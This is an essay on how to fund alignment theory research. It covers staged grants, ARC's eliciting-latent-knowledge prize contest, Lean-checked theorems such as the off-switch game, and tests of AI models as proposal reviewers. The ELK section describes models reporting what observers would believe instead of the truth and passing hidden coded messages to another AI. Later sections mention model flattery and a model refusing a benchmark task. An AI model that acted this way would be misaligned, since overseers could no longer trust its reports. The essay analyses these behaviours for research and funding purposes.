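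Funders also care about what would have happened without their money. They could ask reviewers for two forecasts, one if they fund the project and one if they don't. The difference between the two can easily be noise, and *Some thoughts on conditional forecasts* suggests distrusting it when it is smaller than the method's usual error. If a reviewer says 40% with the grant and 35% without it, the funder has learned very little about the grant's effect.

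### Staged grants

A staged grant starts with a small award, and the funder renews it if the researcher gets results that both sides named in advance. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it gave MIRI one year of support and planned to reassess. However, the review that led to the larger grant concerned a result MIRI already had.

There is little controlled evidence on staged grants, but a simple calculation shows what their value depends on. Suppose a funder has $3 million and a full project costs $300,000, including $60,000 for the first stage. One project in five is worthwhile, and nobody can tell which ones at the start.

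| First-stage target | Worthwhile projects that meet it | Other projects that meet it | Projects started | Worthwhile projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full grants) | n/a | n/a | 10 | 2.0 |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 19 | 3.1 |
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Hard on ambitious work | 30% | 40% | 20 | 1.2 |

If the target is informative, the funder saves enough on dropped projects to start almost twice as many and complete 50% more worthwhile ones. An easy target gains the funder nothing and adds paperwork for everyone. If the best projects are slow to show results, staging is worse than funding ten projects in full at the start.

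Applicants have an incentive to propose easy targets, especially if their salary depends on renewal. The funder can ask reviewers to forecast, before the grant starts, how likely the applicant is to meet each target. If they all say 95%, they will learn almost nothing if the applicant meets the target, and the funder should ask for another one. The funder should also check whether the target addresses the reviewers' doubts about the proposal. A lemma that only half of similar applicants would prove is a good test of skill, but if the proposal's weak point is its assumptions, the lemma is about as useful as an easy target.

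Interpreting a failed theory project is harder. Suppose reviewers think a conjecture is 60% likely to be true, and that a year's work would produce a proof half the time if it is true. A year without a proof lowers their estimate to 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. That's a modest change for a year's salary, and the researcher may have been unlucky. A counterexample would lower the estimate to zero. An explanation of why a definition lets in trivial cases can also save other theorists from repeating the attempt.

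Funders should therefore renew a grant if the researcher produces either a proof or a convincing reason why there isn't one. Researchers would then have less reason to choose easy targets, because either result on a doubtful conjecture would earn renewal. In a social-media thread, the biologist Carl Bergstrom argues that paying researchers the same whatever they find would free them to take risks, but that funders can't do this completely because they can't distinguish bad luck from loafing. A worked-out counterexample helps with this problem because it is good evidence that the researcher was working.

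Some projects will produce neither within a year. A short first stage also lacks the security that makes long-term support for people attractive, so it suits new applicants better than theorists who have already shown how they work.

### A prize contest in alignment theory

With a prize, funders judge the work after it is done. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation that Paul Christiano founded, ran a contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train a model to answer straightforward questions truthfully when it has the information to do so.

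ARC's main example is a diamond in a room with a camera. A thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show that it's still there. An AI system that predicts what will happen may have inferred that the diamond is gone. But people training it to answer questions can reward only answers that look right to them, so it may learn to report what someone watching the camera would believe. Contestants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest answer instead.

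The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known ways for ELK proposals to fail. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived all of them and the judges had to invent a new counterexample. An idea that was new to ARC and either very promising or hard to break could earn $50,000.

For example, some contestants proposed rewarding the model when its answers helped a second AI system with a task. The judges replied that the model could pass information to its partner in code, through its choice of words. They thought such codes would nearly always be available, so entries defeated by this objection got only an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Other entries blocked the simple codes, and the judges could defeat them only by assuming that the model could hide messages in plausible details that nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. They considered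 this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded these entries prizes.

*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The judges admitted that they made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They also warned that not winning a prize "isn't a consistent signal" about a proposal's value, because interesting entries could fail the counterexample test.

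This is still a clearer standard than most grant panels have. Two judges can settle by argument whether an objection ARC has already published breaks a proposal. ARC could ask this question because it had already decided that the problem was worth solving in the worst case. The contest did not test that decision, so the organiser had judged relevance instead of the reviewers.

ARC also wanted to bring new people into the subject. *Consider trying the ELK contest* describes the contest as mostly a way to find potential hires. By that measure, an entry that independently rediscovered a familiar idea could be a success.

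Prizes also raise a problem of credit. ARC gave some prizes for ideas that people had posted before the contest. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one of those winners estimated that they would have been half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. The quarter comes from the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, without the winner, and half the idea's value if it comes second, which averages to a quarter. Few winners will make this calculation for their own prize, and a theorem often builds on more than one earlier idea.

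### Why judging finished work favours risk

In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) give a theoretical argument for rewarding results. They assume that scientists value a study by how much it changes people's beliefs.

In their example, a researcher could find out for certain whether there is life on Mars. 70% of scientists in the field are already convinced that there isn't, and 30% that there is. The study is worth 1 to each scientist it proves wrong and 0 to the rest. A researcher in the minority expects it to prove 70% of the field wrong, and so values it at 0.7. Reviewers of the finished work will see the surprising result and reward it, but reviewers of a proposal have only their own expectations. If each asks what they would learn, everyone answers "nothing", and the proposal is worth 0.

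The reviewers could instead ask how much the study would change other people's minds. The 70% would then value it at 0.3 and the 30% at 0.7, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. So a funder can recover some of the benefit by rewording the question, without offering a prize. Gross and Bergstrom say funders often don't specify which question reviewers should ask.

The model leaves out competition between researchers and assumes that the possible studies are about equally important. The paper also doesn't claim that more risk would be better for science. For alignment theory, the main difficulty is that a surprising result has to change minds. A proof can change minds about a disputed conjecture, and counterexamples did so many times in ARC's contest. Neither would change minds about whether a theorem's assumptions fit real systems, so judging research after it is done loses much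 of its advantage in those disputes.

Researchers need money before they have results, and prizes pay only afterwards. ARC paid about $1,400 per proposal on average, less than a week of a $100,000 salary. An earlier AI Alignment Prize divided $15,000 among six winners from over 40 entries, and *Announcement*, by Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, describes it as a success. Sums this size can pay for a weekend of spare-time work. Someone giving up a year's salary of $100,000 for a 10% chance at a prize would need the prize to be $1 million to break even on average, and more if they dislike risk. Bergstrom points out that a funder can spread that risk over many projects, which a single scientist usually can't do.

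Prizes favour people who already have a job or savings. They make sense as an addition to grants, for short problems with an agreed test.

### Preregistration and rejected proposals

In *Reforming research funding*, Bornmann and Schweiger (2025) propose combining grant review with registered reports. In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses and methods before collecting data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Under the proposal, funders could rely on that approval. A funder could automatically pay for accepted plans, review them jointly with the journal, give successful applicants vouchers, hold a lottery among the accepted plans, or let the research community vote.

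Reviewers would then check the methods once instead of twice, and even unfunded plans would be published. Bornmann and Schweiger also expect more support for risky research, because journal reviewers don't have to worry about wasting a funder's money. Gross and Bergstrom's model implies the opposite. Registered reports are still plans, so reviewers who ask what they would learn from them will mark down surprising ideas, just as grant panels do. Reviewers could avoid this by judging only whether the method was sound, but someone else would then have to decide which sound plans to fund. The proposal is a short commentary without trial data, and it recommends pilots.

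Theorists seldom have a protocol to register, since choosing the method is often most of the work. They could register a conjecture, the definitions it uses, and what they would count as failure. That would make it harder to quietly weaken a definition until the theorem holds. Theorists should still be free to change a definition for a good reason, as long as the change is visible.

The most useful part for a funder may be the public record of plans it turned down. Bornmann and Schweiger cite studies in which the best rejected proposals did better than accepted ones on bibliometric measures. A funder can learn whether this is true of its own decisions only by tracking the applicants it rejects. Few of the practices in this section require such tracking, but all of them would benefit from it.

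The Alignment Project could start with the 41 applicants it rejected after reading a full proposal. Three and five years later, it could ask them whether they did the work anyway, who paid for it, and what they found. It could then also score reviewers' forecasts of what would happen without a grant. People from several schools could compare the results with those of the 60 winners, without being told who had won.

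Comparing the winners with the rejected applicants would be unfair to the rejected applicants, who had less money and some of whom will have left the field. If the winners did better, the grants themselves might explain it. If the rejected applicants did as well without the grants, the funder would have good reason to doubt its selection. Asking 41 people for an update costs very little compared with £27 million.

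## Proof checkers and AI models as reviewers

Funders who are short of reviewers can use software for some of the work. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, and AI models can now find many of the proofs. But finding and checking a proof doesn't show whether its assumptions fit real AI systems. AI models have planned experiments more efficiently than human experts when scores came back within hours, but they did worse than researchers at picking the better of two safety proposals.

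### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Anyone who trusts that program doesn't need to read the proof, but still has to read the theorem's statement.

In a simplified version of the off-switch game, a well-known model in alignment theory, an AI system must decide whether to take an action without knowing its value to the user, u. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for an answer. The user knows u and allows the action if u is positive and blocks it otherwise, so waiting is worth max(u, 0). The theorem is that waiting is, on average, at least as good as the better of the other two options.

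The proof is short. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its average can't be less than u's average or 0. If the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20, acting is worth −2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6.

In Lean, the theorem looks like this for n possible cases, where case i has probability `p i` and value `u i`:

```
theorem waiting_is_no_worse {n : ℕ} (p u : Fin n → ℝ) (hp : ∀ i, 0 ≤ p i) :
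    max (∑ i, p i * u i) 0 ≤ ∑ i, p i * max (u i) 0
```

The only assumption is `hp`, that no probability is negative. Nothing here mentions an AI system, a user or a switch, and the same two lines would apply to an investor who can back out of a deal.

Lean settles only one of the four questions a reviewer has to answer about a proposal, which is whether the theorem is proved. A reviewer still has to decide whether `max (u i) 0`, which implies that the user never makes a mistake, is a good description of a person supervising an AI system. Suppose instead that the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, and that the action has a 95% chance of being worth 10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 8.5, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. If the user is wrong more than about 10% of the time, the system does better by not asking. The theorem is still true, but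 it doesn't apply to this user. The theorem also assumes that the system's goal is the user's benefit and that the system can't talk the user into a bad decision.

A theorem can also be true only because its definitions or assumptions apply to nothing. If a theorist defines "deceptive" so strictly that no system qualifies, Lean will accept a proof that some training method never produces a deceptive system. A funder can guard against this by also asking for Lean proofs that at least one system satisfies the theorem's assumptions and at least one counts as deceptive. Even artificial examples are enough to rule out the problem.

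### Proofs are getting cheap

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Its research system, which runs on an AI model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

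AI systems can also check old proofs. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human-written proof takes about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, supervised by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Software can increasingly find gaps like those an outside reviewer found in one of MIRI's proofs in 2016, and it can do so before a paper is shared with anyone.

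When applicants can use AI models to prove theorems, a theorem's difficulty tells a funder less about the applicant's ability. Suppose an excellent theorist would prove a certain lemma 60% of the time and an ordinary one 20% of the time. A proof then triples the odds that the applicant is excellent rather than ordinary. If both use an AI model that proves such lemmas 90% of the time and try the rest themselves, their success rates become 96% and 92%, and a proof raises those odds by only about 4%.

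Cheap proofs don't raise the value of a proposal much either. In the earlier example, the first reviewer gave a 0.5 chance of a proof and put the overall chance that the grant would help at 1.5%. Raising the chance of a proof to 0.95 brings the overall chance to 2.9%, but less of the benefit would be due to the grant, because somebody else could get the same proof for the price of running the model.

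A funder could therefore give the applicant's main lemma to an AI model before deciding on the grant. If the model proves the lemma, the applicant can spend the money on the next problem, and if it finds a counterexample, the funder and the applicant have both saved a year. Proving the lemma would be a poor milestone for a staged grant in any case, since nearly everyone would now meet it.

More of the decision then depends on whether the applicant has chosen a good question. frmsaul (2026) argues similarly in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that AI systems can take over experimental safety research tasks with an easily measured score, but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Proof-finding models matter least for proposals that ask for time to look for a definition, because those don't yet contain a lemma to prove.

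### When a score comes back within hours

Could AI models judge the question too? The most impressive results come from tests where the model didn't have to.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models plan experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. A separate agent did the coding. The model being tested described an experiment to that agent, read the results and planned the next experiment, until it had used 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

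Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled about every 15 months.

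Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed them to give quick feedback, so a model that picks a bad experiment can use the result to pick a better one. A grant reviewer makes one decision and may never learn whether it was right. The test is a good reason to use models to criticise the experiments in a proposal, but it gives no evidence that they can identify problems worth solving.

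Anthropic published a test closer to alignment in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on public benchmarks. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

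The researchers never saw any results and could not revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all the methods were equally good, the top score would average about 2.6 standard errors above the true value with 150 methods, and about one standard error above it with four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per fault.

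In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, probably because an agent could test an opening idea and drop it within hours. Funders of alignment theory choose between ideas that nobody can test that fast, so the opening idea may matter more there.

Choosing questions seems to be harder for AI models than designing studies. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

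### Choosing between safety proposals

AI models did worst on the test that most resembles a grant panel. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were all for experimental work. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, narrowly better than guessing. No other model was clearly better than chance. Researchers who had not taken part in the discussion picked the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

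That 77% is for easy cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Without the two-point rule, agreement with researchers from a separate discussion was much lower. These figures are for proposals that answered the same question.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
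|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

A coin toss would give 50%. Discussion helped only when the researchers were confident, and overall it did not make separate pairs agree more, which fits what Pier and colleagues saw in NIH panels. A funder could easily record each reviewer's confidence and give more weight to confident judgements.

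A model may also do somewhat better in a real competition than the 60% suggests, because most proposals in an open funding call answer different questions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals did so, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. Models seemed to reward proposals for answering the question posed, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. However, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion.

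The recorded discussions suggest a more modest use for AI. In 32% of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or missed earlier work. An assistant can point to the relevant passage or paper, which the reviewer can check immediately. Another 44% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and nobody can check an assistant's opinion on those questions.

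In *TASTE*, the right answer is another researcher's preference, and no later result can correct it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from machine-learning papers and labelled them with conference reviewers' soundness scores. A model could get every answer right by copying the reviewers' judgments, including their mistakes. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison requires only a year's wait, but it rewards a model for predicting what a field will do next, even if the field is pursuing the wrong ideas.

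The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, has compared human and AI ratings of finished economics and policy papers. Its *Grant Proposal* describes a pilot with 55 papers, each with at least two human evaluations. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro correlated with the human ratings at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion.

The model's agreement with the experts may be better than it sounds, because the human ratings are noisy too. Suppose The Unjournal's experts agree about as well as NeurIPS reviewers, whose ratings have a correlation of 0.26. A third expert's ratings would then correlate at only 0.33 with the average of the first two, and even a perfect estimate of expert opinion would reach only 0.64. On that assumption, the model predicts the experts' average rating better than another expert would. But AI ratings of single papers could differ greatly from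 the experts'. Human experts put a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, while another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, put it at the 87th. The Unjournal calls these results very preliminary, and they measure agreement with experts, not whether a paper's claims held up.

### Tests of conceptual reasoning

None of these tests used theoretical alignment proposals. The closest test measures whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can often agree on the quality of an objection even when they can't agree on the answer to the question.

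One item in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human experts rated this objection as worthless or nearly so, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the objection's strength at 0.9 out of 1 and called the supposed mistake a well-known fallacy. It had apparently matched the objection to a familiar one without checking whether it applied to this argument.

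Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged version of this dataset with two other tests. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, 98% of which Fable 5 answered correctly. On the combined scale, where random guessing scores 0, the best model scored 73.6 in August 2026, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on the argument ratings in about a year.

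Epoch AI explains that a model's score for rating arguments is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average rating. A model that scored highly would be very useful to an alignment panel, for example in sorting strong objections to a theorem's assumptions from weak ones, but it would still be matching particular people's judgement. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments, and most had no second rater. The raters agreed well where their ratings overlapped, but they work closely together, and a theorist from another school of thought might rate some of the arguments differently.

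### What funders and applicants are doing

In September 2026 the public funder UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, including more screening by staff and interviews for higher-risk awards. It will also explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares AI's conclusions on past applications with UKRI's actual decisions, and promises to keep human judgement central. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports a target of 90 days for applicant-led bids.

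UKRI also gave £106,078 to a project that tests AI in four roles: screening out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the other reviews, and scoring single criteria such as originality. According to The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, the researchers have rare access to unfunded applications as well as funded ones.

Comparing AI with past decisions is a sensible first step, but a model that agreed with every decision would just repeat the panels' errors more cheaply. The most interesting cases are the disagreements. UKRI could find out what became of the applications that the panel rejected but the model would have funded. The model's training data would need to end before the decisions were made, because later data might include the projects' outcomes.

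Applicants also use AI, and may be sending more applications because of it. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) says people partly blame AI for the growing competition at UKRI, but tighter finances have also left researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win them. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* doesn't ban the tools, but it lets UKRI reject applications and bar applicants for misconduct involving them.

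In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) expect panels to rely more on preliminary data, collaborations and past delivery as AI makes good writing common, though all three partly reflect earlier funding. They suggest small preparation grants for people who have a good question but no means yet of investigating it. Alignment theory is particularly exposed because its funders make many decisions on short statements, and an AI model can write 500 plausible words on why a theorem matters for safety whether or not the applicant has thought about it. Questioning the applicant for ten minutes about the theorem's assumptions would reveal more about their understanding.

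### How AI reviewers could go wrong

Running the same model ten times averages out random variation, but every run has the same blind spots. Even Kohli's nine different models were equivalent to only about two independent judges. The problem gets worse if several funders use the same model. Suppose five funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing an unusual proposal. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five follow the verdict of one model that also has a 20% chance of backing it, the chance is only 20%.

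Flattery is harder to detect than harshness. A reviewer can check a model's objection to a proof or an assumption, but if the model reports no problems, the reviewer can't tell whether it found none or was being agreeable. Cooper and colleagues warn that training a model to please its users can worsen its judgement, and that safety training could make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. A funder can check for flattery by submitting the same proposal twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's. When comparing two proposals, it should also swap their order, because order alone changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points in *TASTE*.

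Models may also favour what is already common in the literature. When Chen and colleagues' agents proposed methods to counter flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach from an earlier paper. A separate study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026), found that strong models produce reasonable ideas but a narrower range of them than people do. Neither study tested whether models also mark down unusual ideas when reviewing them, but a funder looking for unfamiliar ideas shouldn't let a model reject proposals on its own.

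Applicants with access to the funder's AI model, or a similar one, can also use it to score 150 drafts in an evening and submit the one that scores highest. That draft's score will be too high, for the same reason that the top score among 150 training methods is too high. Its remaining flaws will tend to be ones the model can't detect. Bowkis and colleagues fear the same problem with AI systems that learn from human approval.

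Finally, the companies that train the leading models have a stake in how some proposals are judged. For example, a funder might use a company's model to review a proposal that aims to show that the company's main safety technique fails for more capable systems. No study described here tested whether this conflict of interest biases a model's reviews. Funders could check by changing the company's name in the proposal and by comparing models from rival developers, though rivals that rely on the same technique would have the same stake. A model may also refuse to assess a proposal, in which case the funder would need a human reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks.
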